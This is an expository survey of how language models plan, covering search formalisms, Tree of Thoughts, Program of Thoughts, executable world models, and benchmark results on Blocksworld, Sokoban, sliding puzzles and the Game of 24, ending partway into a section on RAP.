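# Tree of Thoughts, Program of Thoughts and World Models as Code: Language Models That Plan with Search and Executed Programs

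## Planning problems and the work a language model can hand to a program

In artificial intelligence, planning means finding a sequence of actions that leads from a starting situation to a desired one. Computer scientists have treated it as a search problem since the 1950s, in which a program works out the result of each available action, then of each action that could follow, until it finds a sequence that reaches the goal. More recently, researchers have given the same problems to large language models, which are programs trained on very large amounts of text to predict how a text continues.

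A language model can write out a plan by itself, or engineers can connect it to software that does part of the work, such as a search procedure, a code interpreter, a formal planner, or a simulator that the model wrote itself. Tree of Thoughts and Program of Thoughts are two well-known designs for these hybrid systems, which differ mostly in how they divide the planning between the model and the program.

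### A locked door on a 3 by 3 grid

Picture a grid of nine cells. An agent stands in the bottom left corner, a key lies in the top left corner, and a locked door fills the bottom right corner. The task is to get the agent into the doorway. This puzzle already has all the parts of a planning problem:

- The states are the situations that can occur. Here a state records which cell the agent is in and whether it holds the key. Nine cells times two makes 18 combinations, and one of them (in the doorway without the key) is impossible, which leaves 17.
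- The actions are north, south, east, west and "pick up".
- The transition function is the rule that gives the next state from the current state and an action. From the start, "north" leads to the middle left cell. A move into the doorway works only if the agent holds the key.
- The start state is the bottom left corner, without the key.
- The goal is any state with the agent in the doorway.

A plan is a sequence of actions that reaches the goal. The shortest plans here take seven actions, such as north, north, pick up, south, south, east, east.

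In *Automating Thought of Search*, Cao, Katz and colleagues write a planning problem as ⟨S, A, s₀, S_G, f⟩, where S is the set of states, A the set of actions, s₀ the start state, S_G the set of goal states, and f a transition function that maps a state and an action to a state. In *Testing the Planning Claims of LLM-Based Agents against Formal Semantics*, Miró López-Feliu and colleagues (2026) leave f undefined for illegal moves, which lets them distinguish two kinds of failure. A plan is executable if every action is legal when the agent takes it, and valid if it also ends in a goal state. "East, east" is not executable, because the locked door blocks the second move. "North, north, pick up" is executable but not valid, because it leaves the agent in the wrong corner.

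Classical planners, the search programs built for such problems, read the transition function in a compact notation rather than as a list of all state pairs. The notation is usually PDDL, the Planning Domain Definition Language. *PlanBench* (Valmeekam, Olmo and colleagues, 2022) explains that each PDDL action has preconditions, which must hold for the action to be legal, and effects, which are the facts that become true or stop being true. For "pick up", the precondition is that the agent and the key share a cell, and the effects are that the agent holds the key and the key is no longer on the grid.

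Six kinds of test task come up again and again in research on language models and planning:

- In the Game of 24, a player combines four given numbers, each used once, by addition, subtraction, multiplication and division to make 24.
- In Blocksworld, a robot hand rearranges stacks of blocks one block at a time and can lift only a block with nothing on top of it.
- In the Tower of Hanoi, a player moves a pile of n disks between three pegs, one disk at a time and never a larger disk onto a smaller one, which takes at least 2ⁿ − 1 moves.
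- In Sokoban, a worker in a warehouse pushes boxes onto marked squares but cannot pull them, so a single bad push can make the puzzle unsolvable.
- ARC grid puzzles, from the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus, show a few pairs of coloured grids, and the solver has to work out the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second and apply it to a new grid.
- ARC games, the interactive successor to those puzzles, put the player in an unfamiliar turn-based game on a 64 by 64 grid without explaining the controls or the goal.

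In the first four tasks, the solver knows the transition function and the goal from the start. An ARC game also has both, but the player must discover them by acting, as *ARC-AGI-3* (ARC Prize Foundation, 2026) describes. The static ARC puzzles fit the definition of a planning problem only loosely, since the answer is a grid and not a sequence of actions. Like the games, they require the solver to infer a rule from little evidence.

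### Why search gets expensive, and what it can guarantee

If b actions are available in every state and a plan needs d actions, there are bᵈ possible sequences of that length. The number b is called the branching factor and d the depth. The grid has five actions, so there are 25 sequences of length two, 78,125 of length seven and about 6.1 billion of length fourteen.

Most of these include illegal moves. In the bottom left corner, for example, only two of the five actions are legal. There are 870 legal sequences of length seven, which corresponds to an average branching factor of about 2.6. Six of these sequences are plans, and all six fetch the key the same way but take different routes from there to the door. Ruling out illegal moves helps a great deal, but the number of sequences still grows two- or threefold with each extra step.

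A better method is to remember which states the search has already visited. Breadth-first search looks at every state one step away, then every state two steps away, and so on. If it keeps a list of visited states, it never needs to expand more than 17 states on this grid. But the number of states can also grow exponentially. Each light switch added to the room, either on or off, doubles it, so ten switches would turn 17 states into 17,408.

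Some famous test tasks are tiny by this measure. *Planning with Language Models Through The Lens of Efficiency* (Katz, Kokel and colleagues, 2024) counts at most 1 + 36 + 648 + 3,888 = 4,573 states for the Game of 24. The first move can lead to 36 states because there are six ways to choose two of the four numbers and six results for each pair: a sum, a product, two differences and two quotients. Each state with three numbers left has 18 continuations, and each state with two left has six. An ordinary program can search all of these states in milliseconds, so a language model's high score on the game can look more impressive than it is.

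A planner is sound if it returns only valid plans, and complete if it finds a plan whenever one exists. On the grid, breadth-first search with a correct transition function is both. It can also prove that no plan exists. If the key lay behind the door, for example, the search would stop after exploring all eight states it can reach without finding a plan.

The same two words apply to the parts of a planner, such as the successor function, which is code that lists every state reachable from a given state in one legal action. Cao and colleagues call it sound if every transition it lists is real, and complete if it lists all the real ones. If the code ignores the locked door, it is unsound, and the search returns the invalid plan "east, east". If the code leaves out "pick up", it is sound but incomplete, and the search finds no plan even though one exists. Leaving out only "west" also makes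 the code incomplete, but does no harm here because no shortest plan goes west. *Language Models For Generalised PDDL Planning* (2025) reports that, in experiments with planning programs written by language models, soundness matters for performance while completeness is not always necessary.

### The language model and the software around it

A language model works on tokens, which are words or fragments of words. Given a prompt x and the tokens written so far, it assigns a probability p(yₜ | x, y₁, …, yₜ₋₁) to every possible next token. Software picks one according to these probabilities, appends it, and runs the model again. Sharon (2026) points out in *Tree of Thoughts as a Classical Heuristic Search Problem* that nothing in this process guarantees that an action's preconditions hold or that the goal is reachable. A model may well write a correct plan, but no step in the process checks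 it.

A chain of thought is a series of intermediate steps that the model writes before its answer. In *Tree of Thoughts*, Yao, Yu and colleagues (2023) describe this formally. The model samples thoughts z₁, …, zₙ one after another, each depending on the problem and the earlier thoughts, and then samples the answer given the problem and all the thoughts. On the grid, the first thought might be that the door is locked and the agent should fetch the key. Each thought becomes part of the text the model continues from, so the chain serves as a scratchpad. An early mistake also stays in that text and can cause errors in all the later thoughts and the answer.

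Reasoning models take this further. Developers train them by reinforcement learning, which rewards successful outputs, to write a long chain of thought before answering. OpenAI's o1 and o3 were the first prominent examples. The chain can include false starts and corrections, so the model can do something like a search within its own text, but it must also keep track of the whole search there.

In a tool call, the model writes a request in an agreed format, typically a function name and some arguments. Outside software runs the function and adds the result to the model's text. The function might execute Python code or look something up on the web. In an interactive task, Miro-Lopez-Feliu and colleagues distinguish calls that only inspect the world from calls that change it, which is useful when a wrong move has serious consequences.

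The harness is the software that feeds the model observations, keeps its history, offers it tools and carries out its actions. *Harness Engineering* (2026) gives the common shorthand that an agent is a model plus a harness. In *What makes a harness a harness*, Macedo (2026) says a system needs four things to qualify: a loop of reasoning, acting and observing; an interface through which the model can perceive and change its environment; a way to manage what enters the model's text window; and at least one control, such as a limit or a check, that does not depend on the model following instructions. Researchers also use "harness" for software that runs a model through a benchmark and grades it.

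According to *Can LLMs Improve Their Own Harness?* (2026), the harness in an ARC game may show the model a picture, a grid of symbols, a summary of the objects or a list of what just changed, and the benchmark doesn't prescribe any of these. Two scores for one model can therefore come from rather different systems. In a tool-free evaluation, at one extreme, the model may reason in text but cannot run code, use a search program or consult an outside checker.

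### Five jobs, and who does them

However one plans a route through the grid, the work consists of five jobs.

1. Proposing moves. From the start, the legal candidates are north and east.
2. Predicting their results. After "north", the agent is in the middle left cell, still without the key.
3. Judging progress, that is, estimating which partial plans look promising. Distance to the door is a bad guide here, because the first two moves of every shortest plan lead away from it.
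4. Choosing what to explore next. The search can continue from the newest state or go back to an older one.
5. Checking the finished plan. This means running all seven actions from the start and confirming that each is legal and that the last one ends in the doorway.

Sharon divides Tree of Thoughts into four components: proposal, evaluation, search strategy and goal test. Prediction is not a separate component because a state in Tree of Thoughts is the sequence of thoughts so far, and the situation that results from them remains implicit. Prediction deserves its own column, though, because much of the difference between hybrid systems is in how they handle it. A survey by Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), *Bridging the Agent-World Gap*, sorts simulated environments by whether the language model itself predicts what an action will do or writes code that makes the prediction.

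The table gives each method in its basic form. "Program" covers any ordinary software, including code that the model wrote earlier.

| Method | What the model writes | Proposes moves | Predicts results | Judges progress | Chooses what to explore next | Checks the finished plan |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chain of thought | Steps and an answer | Model | Model | Model | Model, along one line of text | Model, if at all |
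| Tree of Thoughts | Candidate steps and ratings | Model | Model | Model | Program | Program after the search, or model |
| Program of Thoughts | A program that computes the answer | Model | Program | No separate step | Model, in writing the program | No separate step |
| Formal planner | A problem description in PDDL | Program | Program | Program | Program | Program |
| Search problem as code | A successor function and a goal test | Program | Program | No separate step | Program | Program |
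| Executable world model | A simulator, often with a planner | Either | Program | Either | Either | Program, in the simulator |

In Tree of Thoughts, the model proposes a step such as "13 − 9 = 4" for the Game of 24 and writes down which numbers remain. The search program decides which of these partial solutions to keep, but it does no arithmetic on them. If the model wrote "13 − 9 = 5", the search would continue with an invalid number. In *Program of Thoughts Prompting* (Chen, Ma and colleagues, 2022), the model writes the calculation as code and an interpreter computes the result. This prevents the arithmetic slip, but it doesn't provide a search unless the model writes one.

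The bottom row varies most. An executable world model is a program, written by a language model, that predicts what each action does in an environment. In *Executable World Models for ARC-AGI-3 in the Era of Coding Agents* (Rodionov, 2026), the language model also writes a planner. A helper program then carries out the plan in the real game, compares each predicted frame with the observed one, and stops at the first mismatch. In other designs, the language model chooses the moves itself and uses the world model only to try them out.

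Katz and colleagues show that a method that calls the model to expand or rate states makes more calls as it visits more states, whereas a successor function written once can serve every problem of the same kind. Where the table puts the model inside a search, this is a practical reason to use a program instead, even when the model would do the job tolerably well.

A planner can work correctly and still return a bad plan, because the description it receives may be wrong. If the model's PDDL file omits the lock, the planner will return "east, east" and the plan will pass the planner's own check. Cao and colleagues therefore validate every solution separately, even though a standard search algorithm produced it. The problem is worse for executable world models, because the system is never given the true rules. Its main test is replay verification, which runs the recorded actions through the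 program and requires its predictions to match what the agent observed. As Rodionov (2026) notes in *Do Coding Agents Need Executable World Models, Simplification, and Verification*, a match shows that the program is consistent with past observations, but not that it is right about untried situations. A simulator of the grid could match a hundred recorded moves and still have the door wrong if the agent had never walked into it.

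A model with tools can also move between rows. Given a Python interpreter and the grid puzzle, it might reason in text, write a breadth-first search, run it and then check the output in text. A tool-free evaluation rules out most of this, because the model must do all five jobs in its own text.

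## How well language models plan without tools

Scores on tests of planning without tools have changed so quickly that they mean little without a date. In 2023 the best language models failed on most problems with three to five blocks. By 2026 one model solved more tasks than the planners that had won the 2023 International Planning Competition.

### PlanBench and its renamed blocks

Much of the early evidence comes from PlanBench, a test suite that Valmeekam and colleagues first released in 2022. It has eight kinds of task, including checking a given plan and predicting the state after a series of actions. Researchers usually quote the figure for plan generation on 600 Blocksworld problems, each with three to five blocks and a solution of 2 to 16 steps.

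The prompt describes four actions in plain English (pick up, unstack, put down, stack) and their restrictions, such as that the hand must be empty before it lifts a block. It then gives either one solved example ("one-shot") or none ("zero-shot"), followed by the new problem. A parser turns the model's answer into PDDL, and a validator runs it. Any valid plan counts as correct, even if it is not the shortest. In one sample answer, GPT-4 lifts a red block and puts it down again unnecessarily, taking six steps instead of four, and the plan is still marked correct. If the parser can't find a plan in the answer, the model gets no credit.

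Blocksworld is one of the oldest examples in AI, so any large model's training data probably contains many solved cases. PlanBench therefore includes "Mystery" versions with the same problems under different names. "Pick up" becomes "attack", "unstack" becomes "feast", and the fact that a block is on the table becomes "planet". Another version uses random strings. A classical planner doesn't use the names' meanings, so all these versions are the same problem to it. Drew McDermott introduced this trick to the planning competition in 1998 to check that the competing planners were general.

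The renaming should lower a model's score if the model relies on remembered text about blocks, but not if it works from the stated preconditions and effects. The test is good but imperfect, because misleading words might distract a solver that does reason, and a model might recognise the old puzzle under its new names.

### From GPT-3 to o1-preview

Language models planned poorly in the first tests. *On the Planning Abilities of Large Language Models* (Valmeekam, Sreedharan and colleagues, 2023) reported that GPT-3 solved 6 of 600 Blocksworld problems and GPT-4 solved 206, both with one solved example in the prompt. GPT-4 solved only 26 when the problems used misleading names and 12 when they used random strings as names. The researchers also gave 50 people one ordinary Blocksworld problem each, and 39 found a valid plan.

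Asking GPT-4 to write out the state before and after every action raised the number of problems it solved only from 206 to 214. Further training on 1,000 solved problems lifted GPT-3 from 6 to 122, only a fifth of the test. Even when the researchers ignored all preconditions and all the facts that actions make false, about 39% of GPT-4's plans missed the goal, so the failures were not just small mistakes about which moves are legal.

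Over the next year, models got better at ordinary Blocksworld but hardly improved on the renamed versions. That changed in September 2024 with o1-preview, an early release of OpenAI's first reasoning model. *LLMs Still Can't Plan; Can LRMs?* (Valmeekam, Stechly and Kambhampati, 2024) reports tests of the model run within a week of its launch. The table shows how many of the 600 problems each system solved. The prompts to the language models included no solved examples.

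| System | Ordinary names | Misleading names | Random strings |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 210 | 1 | 0 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 376 | 5 | not reported |
| o1-preview | 587 | 317 | 224 |
| Fast Downward (classical planner) | 600 | 600 | 600 |

o1-preview scored 97.8% with ordinary names, 52.8% with misleading ones and 37.3% with random strings. Adding a solved example lowered its score on the misleading version to 41.6%. It took about 40 seconds on an ordinary problem and 111 seconds on one with random strings, while Fast Downward averaged 0.265 seconds on a personal computer.

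Recall of texts about blocks can't easily explain how o1-preview solved 224 problems with random strings in place of ordinary names, so it must have been doing something that GPT-4 was not. But its score fell by 60 points from the ordinary version, so its near-perfect score there depended a good deal on familiar words. *Planning in Strawberry Fields*, the longer study by Valmeekam, Stechly and colleagues (2024), found the same pattern in Logistics, where trucks and planes deliver packages. o1-preview solved 94% of 200 Logistics problems with ordinary names and 52% with random ones.

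o1-preview also did poorly on problems that need longer plans. On 110 Blocksworld problems with 6 to 20 blocks, whose shortest plans take 20 to 40 steps, it solved fewer than 24%, and most of the ones it solved needed fewer than 28 steps.

### Frontier models against classical planners

o1-preview scored 97.8% on the original Blocksworld set, which left little room for improvement, and later tests use much larger problems. In *Frontier Large Language Models Rival State-of-the-Art Planners*, Corrêa, Pereira and Seipp (2025) generated 360 new tasks, 45 in each of eight competition domains. Some Blocksworld tasks have hundreds of blocks. Each model received the problem in PDDL, with solved examples from two other domains, and had one attempt without tools. A validator checked every plan.

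For comparison, the researchers ran three classical planners, giving each 30 minutes and 8 GiB of memory per task. LAMA is the usual baseline in such studies, and Scorpion Maidu and DecStar each won a track of the 2023 competition. The paper first appeared in 2025 and now also covers models from 2026.

| System | Tasks solved (of 360) | With random names |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0 | 0 |
| GPT-4.1 | 20 | 0 |
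| DeepSeek-R1 | 157 | 93 |
| LAMA | 204 | 204 |
| GPT-5 | 205 | 152 |
| DecStar | 227 | 227 |
| Scorpion Maidu | 234 | 234 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 245 | 231 |

GPT-5 matched LAMA, and Gemini 3.1 Pro outperformed both competition winners. Some of the plans were very long, including a valid 1,729-step plan that GPT-5 produced for an elevator problem. These results contradict the old claim that language models cannot plan at all.

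Gemini 3.1 Pro's overall lead comes from two domains with repetitive plans, Childsnack (making sandwiches for children, some with allergies) and Spanner (collecting spanners to tighten nuts). It solved 89 of the 90 tasks there, while Scorpion Maidu solved 53. In the other six domains combined, Scorpion Maidu solved 181 tasks and Gemini solved 156. The planner led by 31 to 16 in Rovers, where the plan has to coordinate several vehicles, and by 22 to 15 in Sokoban.

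Gemini 3.1 Pro solved only 14 fewer tasks when every name was replaced with a random string. Corrêa and colleagues read its reasoning and found that it often recognised four of the domains from their structure alone, for example identifying Sokoban as a puzzle about pushing boxes. But recognition can't be the main reason its score fell so little, because the model solved seven fewer tasks in the four domains it recognised and seven fewer in the four it never did.

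The planners ran on one processor core and typically took a few seconds on the tasks they solved, while the language models ran on large clusters of specialised chips. For a problem already written in PDDL, the planner is still the obvious choice.

### Sokoban, mazes and sliding tiles

In *SokoBench*, Monti, Nicolini and colleagues (2026) simplified Sokoban to a straight corridor with the worker at one end, the goal at the other and one box in between. The correct plan is to repeat the same move until the box reaches the goal. They tested DeepSeek R1, GPT-5-mini and gpt-oss-120b on corridors of 5 to 100 cells, with a limit of 32,768 tokens. Accuracy dropped once a plan needed more than about 25 moves.

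The researchers attribute this mainly to miscounting. If a model loses count with probability p at each cell, its chance of getting through a corridor of length ℓ is roughly (1 − p)^ℓ. An error rate of 2% gives a 60% chance of success at 25 cells and 13% at 100. In other failures, the model repeated the same step until it ran out of tokens, or moved the worker onto the goal square as if the box were not there. None of the three models was the strongest of its time, and a corridor needs no real search, so the result is better evidence of how well models keep track of a long sequence than of how well they plan in general.

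Newer models do much better on proper Sokoban levels. In *Lost in the Grid* (November 2026), Zhang, Tan and colleagues gave models 225 levels with one to three boxes and asked for the whole plan in one response. With the board written as text, GPT-6.1 solved 66.2% of the levels and Gemini 3.8 Flash solved 80.0%. They solved 82.2% and 98.7% of mazes drawn from the same kind of grid. One likely reason for the gap is that a wrong turn in a maze only adds steps, whereas a wrong push in Sokoban can make the level unsolvable.

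The study also tested the separate skills that planning requires. GPT-6.1 correctly predicted the result of a single move on a text board 98.2% of the time, and Gemini 3.8 Flash always did. Both models therefore know the rules, and Zhang and colleagues conclude that the difficulty lies in searching for a plan. GPT-6.1 may also have trouble keeping track of positions, because it gave the worker's correct final position after a series of 5 to 20 moves only 86.7% of the time. When the software let the models make up to three moves at a time and then showed them the new board, GPT-6.1's score on Sokoban rose from 66.2% to 85.3%. Gemini 3.8 Flash, which hardly ever lost track, gained only four points.

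Four of the five open-weight models in the study did little better than chance at predicting even a single move, and they solved almost no levels.

Performance also depends on how the puzzle is written. *Do LLMs Build Spatial World Models?* (2026) reports that three of four models, when prompted to reason, found the shortest path through a maze much more often when the maze was given as a list of connected cells than as a grid of characters.

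Sliding puzzles show most clearly what happens as plans get longer. *Verifiable Efficiency Limits of Innate LLM Planning in Sliding Puzzles* (Cheng and Ling, 2026) tested models on 4 by 4 boards with numbered tiles and one gap. Some boards also had a few fixed blocks. The main set has 320 boards whose shortest solutions take exactly 10, 20, 30 or 40 moves. Each model had to write a complete plan three times per board, without tools or feedback.

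A model's score is the product R × Q × E, where R is the share of plans in which every move is legal, Q is the share of those legal plans that reach the goal, and E is the average ratio of the shortest possible length to the actual length among the plans that succeed. OpenAI's Astra and Anthropic's Fable 5 and Opus 5.5 each produced 960 plans, all of which were legal and reached the goal, so their R and Q were perfect. The prompt asked for a shortest plan, but Astra found one only 27% of the time, Fable 5 24% and Opus 5.5 10%. On a separate set of boards that needed 50 or 60 moves, they still never failed, but Astra used 71 extra moves on average and Opus 5.5 used 99.

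Smaller models failed to reach the goal more often as the plans got longer. The share of Claude Haiku 4.5's legal plans that reached the goal fell from 80% at 10 moves to 32% at 40 moves.

This is a big change from a year earlier. Schepanowski and Ling (2025), in *On the Limits of Innate Planning in Large Language Models*, gave models the smaller 3 by 3 puzzle and, in one experiment, let them choose only among valid moves. No model solved a single puzzle, and many kept returning to earlier positions. GPT-5-mini made nearly 47 moves on average to get about six moves closer to the goal. The two studies used different procedures, so their results are only roughly comparable. The boards in the 2026 study are also easier than random ones, because each has a solution in which every move brings a tile nearer its target. Many sliding puzzles are hard because solving them requires moving some tiles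 away from their targets.

### Search inside the chain of thought

Before reasoning models, language models learned mostly from finished solutions, with few examples of trying a step, failing and going back. In *Stream of Search (SoS)*, Gandhi, Lee and colleagues (2024) tested whether a model could learn to search if the training text included the failures.

Stream of Search uses Countdown, a generalisation of the Game of 24 in which the target can be any number. Suppose the inputs are 74, 24, 36 and 44 and the target is 18. A solution written without the search has three lines: 74 + 24 = 98, 36 + 44 = 80, 98 − 80 = 18. A stream of search starts with several possible first operations, such as 74 − 44 = 30 and 44 − 36 = 8, and labels each resulting set of numbers. It then expands one of these labelled states and moves to another when nothing works. After dozens of dead ends, it returns to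 the state with 30 and 12 left, and ends with 30 − 12 = 18 and a statement that the goal has been reached. The whole search is a single text, so a language model can learn to continue it like any other text.

To produce the training data, the researchers wrote 12 search programs, all variants of breadth-first and depth-first search with simple rules of thumb, and ran them on 500,000 problems. Only 57% of the resulting traces reached the target. The researchers then trained one small model from scratch on these traces and an identical one on clean solutions to all 500,000 problems. On new problems, the model trained on traces solved 51.27%, compared with 25.73% for the model trained on clean solutions, even though the traces contained far fewer correct solutions.

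The model trained on searches was still slightly less accurate than the average of the programs it had learned from. Its task was harder than theirs because it had to do the arithmetic and track the states in its own text, and it made about two arithmetic errors per search.

Gandhi and colleagues then trained the model on its own attempts at many problems, using two methods. In one, they trained it on the attempts that ended in a correct answer. In the other, they used a form of reinforcement learning that rewarded correct and short searches. Each method added five or six points. The improved models also solved about 4% of a set of problems that none of the 12 programs had solved, so they were no longer just copying those programs.

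Reasoning models seem to have learned something similar on a much larger scale, because a chain of thought that tries alternatives and corrects itself earns more reward in training. OpenAI has not disclosed how closely o1's training followed this process, and Valmeekam and colleagues say their account of it is a guess.

*From Pixels to BFS* (2026) found that the strongest multimodal models it tested solve pictures of mazes by turning the picture into a text grid and then searching it step by step in their reasoning. GPT-5.5 solved 96% of the 100 standard mazes this way, but only 4 of 10 very large ones, where the search no longer fitted into its token budget.

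At Google DeepMind, Bohnet, Mozer and colleagues (2026), in *Analysis of Optimality of Large Language Models on Planning Problems*, measured the length of the reasoning directly. They gave Gemini 3 Pro very large Blocksworld problems whose shortest plan has a simple formula. In the main version no two goal blocks share a tower, so the planner has to clear each goal block and then stack them. Every block in the way costs two actions, and every goal block after the first costs two more:

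C = Σ 2 · depth(b) + 2(n − 1)

Here depth(b) is the number of blocks on top of goal block b, and n is the number of goal blocks. If one goal block lies under seven others and another lies under three, the shortest plan has 2 · 10 + 2 = 22 actions.

When Gemini 3 Pro succeeded, it used about 47 tokens of reasoning per step of the shortest plan, whether the plan was short or long. We would expect this if the model works through the problem one move at a time, and in its reasoning summaries it also lists the blocks above each goal block in order. Failed attempts clustered near the upper end of the token range.

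The paper also reports that the model beat both LAMA and an optimal planner on these problems. I would not rely on that comparison, since the planners had only 60 seconds per problem and the problems split into independent parts that a short program could solve. I would also be careful with the claim that Gemini's successful plans were optimal, because in the series with a growing number of goal blocks, the model solved about 58% of the problems but found a shortest plan for only 21%.

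### What internal search cannot guarantee

Breadth-first search is sound and complete because its code does the same work every time. A chain of thought may also do this work in text, but there is no guarantee that it will. The model can skip a check, get a state wrong or revisit a position without detecting the repeat. This is why Corrêa and colleagues ran every plan through a validator before counting it, and why other researchers built such a checker into the system itself, an arrangement called LLM-Modulo.

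A checker can restore soundness by rejecting invalid plans, but it does not generate plans itself. A search that runs out of tokens still returns nothing useful, even if a valid plan exists.

The gap is clearest on impossible problems. Valmeekam and colleagues added a contradictory condition to the goals of 100 Blocksworld problems. o1-preview recognised 27 of them as unsolvable, returned an empty plan for 19 and gave a full, necessarily wrong plan for the other 54. When names were replaced with random strings, it recognised only 16% of the unsolvable problems and declared 11.5% of the solvable ones impossible. Newer models may well do better, but a model's statement that no plan exists is still a judgement, not a proof like the one an exhaustive search provides.

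## Tree of Thoughts and other searches steered by the model

A model that searches inside its own chain of thought has to keep track of every branch it has tried and decide when to abandon one. In 2023, before reasoning models existed, several research groups had an ordinary program do this instead. The program stores the tree, chooses which branch to extend, and calls the language model only for tasks that need some knowledge of the problem, such as suggesting a next step or rating one. Tree of Thoughts is the best-known of these designs.

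### How Tree of Thoughts works

Yao and colleagues arrange partial solutions in a tree. Each node is a state s = [x, z₁, …, zᵢ] containing the problem x and the thoughts so far, and each branch adds one more thought. To apply the method to a new task, a user has to decide what counts as a thought, how the model generates thoughts, how it evaluates states, and which search algorithm to run.

The right size for a thought depends on the task. In the Game of 24 it is one equation, in a crossword it is one word written into the grid, and in a story-writing task it is a short plan for the whole text. A thought should be small enough for the model to produce several different good ones, which rules out a whole book, but large enough for the model to judge whether it helps, which rules out a single token.

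The generator produces k candidate thoughts from a state by either sampling or proposing. Sampling means running the same prompt k times. It suits long thoughts, because two independently written paragraphs are rarely the same. Proposing means asking the model for a list of options in a single answer. This suits short thoughts, because the model has the earlier items in its context as it continues the list and so repeats itself less. Sharon warns that such lists still tend to cluster around a few highly probable ideas.

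The state evaluator also comes in two forms. It can value each state separately, with a number from 1 to 10 or a label such as "sure", "maybe" or "impossible". It can also have the model compare several states and vote for the most promising one, repeating the vote a few times. Voting is useful where no absolute standard exists. For example, picking the most coherent of five passages is easier than rating one passage's coherence from 1 to 10.

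For the search itself, Yao and colleagues use two classical algorithms. Their breadth-first search takes a beam width b and a number of steps T:

1. Start with a set that contains only the problem.
2. Generate k thoughts from every state in the set.
3. Evaluate all the resulting states.
4. Keep the b states with the highest values and discard the others.
5. Repeat from step 2 until T steps are done, then write the answer from the best remaining state.

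Computer scientists usually call this beam search. It is incomplete because it never returns to a state it has discarded, even if that state was the only one that led to a solution. Full breadth-first search, as on the 3 by 3 grid with the locked door, eventually examines every state it can reach.

The depth-first version follows the most promising thought first at each step. It takes a threshold instead of a beam width. When a state's value is at or below the threshold, the program cuts off everything beneath that state and returns to its parent to try the next candidate. The program can therefore undo a bad choice, but it may first spend a long time in the wrong part of the tree.

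### From 4, 9, 10 and 13 to 24

For the Game of 24, Yao and colleagues use beam search with b = 5 and three steps, one for each equation. The model proposes moves as a list and rates each resulting state three times.

Suppose the four numbers are 4, 9, 10 and 13, and the first list contains eight moves. The table shows the labels a reasonable evaluator might give these moves, alongside the correct ones.

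| First move | Numbers left | Plausible label | Is 24 still reachable? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 13 − 9 = 4 | 4, 4, 10 | sure | yes: 4 × (10 − 4) |
| 10 − 4 = 6 | 6, 9, 13 | sure | yes: 6 × (13 − 9) |
| 13 − 10 = 3 | 3, 4, 9 | sure | yes: 4 × (9 − 3) |
| 9 + 10 = 19 | 4, 13, 19 | maybe | yes: 4 × (19 − 13) |
| 4 + 9 = 13 | 10, 13, 13 | maybe | no |
| 10 + 13 = 23 | 4, 9, 23 | maybe | no |
| 4 × 9 = 36 | 10, 13, 36 | maybe | no |
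| 9 × 13 = 117 | 4, 10, 117 | impossible | no |

The evaluator tries a few combinations in text. If it quickly finds one that makes 24, it answers "sure". If the numbers are obviously too big or too small, it answers "impossible", and otherwise it answers "maybe". The program turns these labels into numbers, for instance 2 for "sure", 1 for "maybe" and 0 for "impossible", and adds up each state's three ratings. Here it would keep the three "sure" states and two of the four "maybe" states. One of those two may well be a dead end, but this does no harm as long as a good state is also kept.

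Only seven of the 36 possible first moves can still lead to 24: the four in the table and its three subtractions with the numbers swapped. None of the six ways to combine 4 with 9 works, so a chain of thought that begins with "4 + 9" has failed after three words, although no mistake is visible yet. Yao and colleagues found that about 60% of GPT-4's chains of thought had already failed by the end of the first equation.

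At the second level, the model extends each of the five surviving states. From 4, 4 and 10 it might propose 10 − 4 = 6, which leaves 4 and 6, and label the result "sure". It might also propose 4 × 4 = 16, which leaves 10 and 16. No single operation on these makes 24, so the label should be "impossible". From 6, 9 and 13, the move 13 − 9 = 4 also leaves 4 and 6. The program treats the two routes to 4 and 6 as different states because a state is a sequence of thoughts, so the same position can fill two of the five places.

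At the third level, 4 × 6 = 24 uses up the remaining numbers. The model then combines the three equations into (13 − 9) × (10 − 4) = 24, and a program checks that the result is 24 and that each number appears exactly once.

These settings determine the number of model calls. The model writes one list of moves at the first level and five at each of the next two, for a total of 11 lists. If each list has eight moves at the first two levels and six at the last, there are 8 + 40 + 30 = 78 states, and rating each three times takes 234 more outputs. The total of about 245 short outputs per puzzle fits the 5,500 output tokens per game that Yao and colleagues report, at around 22 tokens per output. With b = 1, the same calculation gives 69 outputs. An ordinary program can search exhaustively without any model calls.

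### What the search gained in 2023

In May 2023, Yao and colleagues tested GPT-4 on 100 fairly hard games from a website that ranks 1,362 games by how long people take to solve them.

| Method | Games solved |
|---|---|
| Direct answer | 7.3% |
| Chain of thought | 4.0% |
| Self-consistency (most common answer of 100 chains) | 9.0% |
| Tree of Thoughts, b = 1 | 45% |
| Tree of Thoughts, b = 5 | 74% |
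| Best of 100 direct answers | 33% |
| Best of 100 chains of thought | 49% |

The last two rows are the fairest comparison. They count a game as solved if any of the 100 attempts is correct, which amounts to giving the model a perfect checker. A hundred chains of thought used more output tokens than the tree search, 6,700 against 5,500, but solved 25 fewer games. The gain therefore can't come only from letting the model write more. The tree search did cost more, at $0.74 per game against $0.47.

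In the crossword test, the model had to fill in 20 puzzles, each a 5 by 5 grid with ten clues. The program ran a depth-first search of at most 100 steps. At each state it listed the letters already fixed for every open clue and asked the model whether a fitting word existed. If the model answered "impossible" for any clue, the program backtracked. Chain of thought got 15.6% of the words right and solved 1% of the puzzles. Tree of Thoughts got 60% of the words right and solved four of the 20 puzzles. Without backtracking, it got 20% of the words right.

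Tree search helped less where the model already did well. On grade-school arithmetic problems, GPT-4 went from 86% with chain of thought to 90% with Tree of Thoughts. On multi-step general-knowledge questions, it went only from 82% to 83%, because its errors came mostly from missing facts, which search doesn't supply. Yao and colleagues estimate that Tree of Thoughts needs 5 to 100 times as many output tokens as chain of thought, and recommend it only for tasks where chain of thought works poorly.

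All of these figures are out of date. The 4% came from a model that wrote three equations in a row without going back. Reasoning models now try alternatives inside the chain of thought, and the strongest ones can write valid plans of hundreds of steps without tools. A puzzle with three steps and at most 4,573 states should be easy for them, although this is inferred from harder problems, not measured on the same 100 games. Their performance on crosswords is harder to predict because crosswords also require knowing rare words.

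### RAP: the model also predicts the next state

Tree of Thoughts works on sequences of thoughts, so after three moves in Blocksworld the system need not have a record of where the blocks are. *Reasoning with Language Model is Planning with World Model* (Hao, Gu and colleagues, 2023) introduced Reasoning via Planning (RAP), which makes the state explicit. In RAP, the same language model acts as an agent that judges actions and as a world model that predicts their effects. According to the survey *When LLM Meets Tree Search* (2026), the model also supplies rewards.

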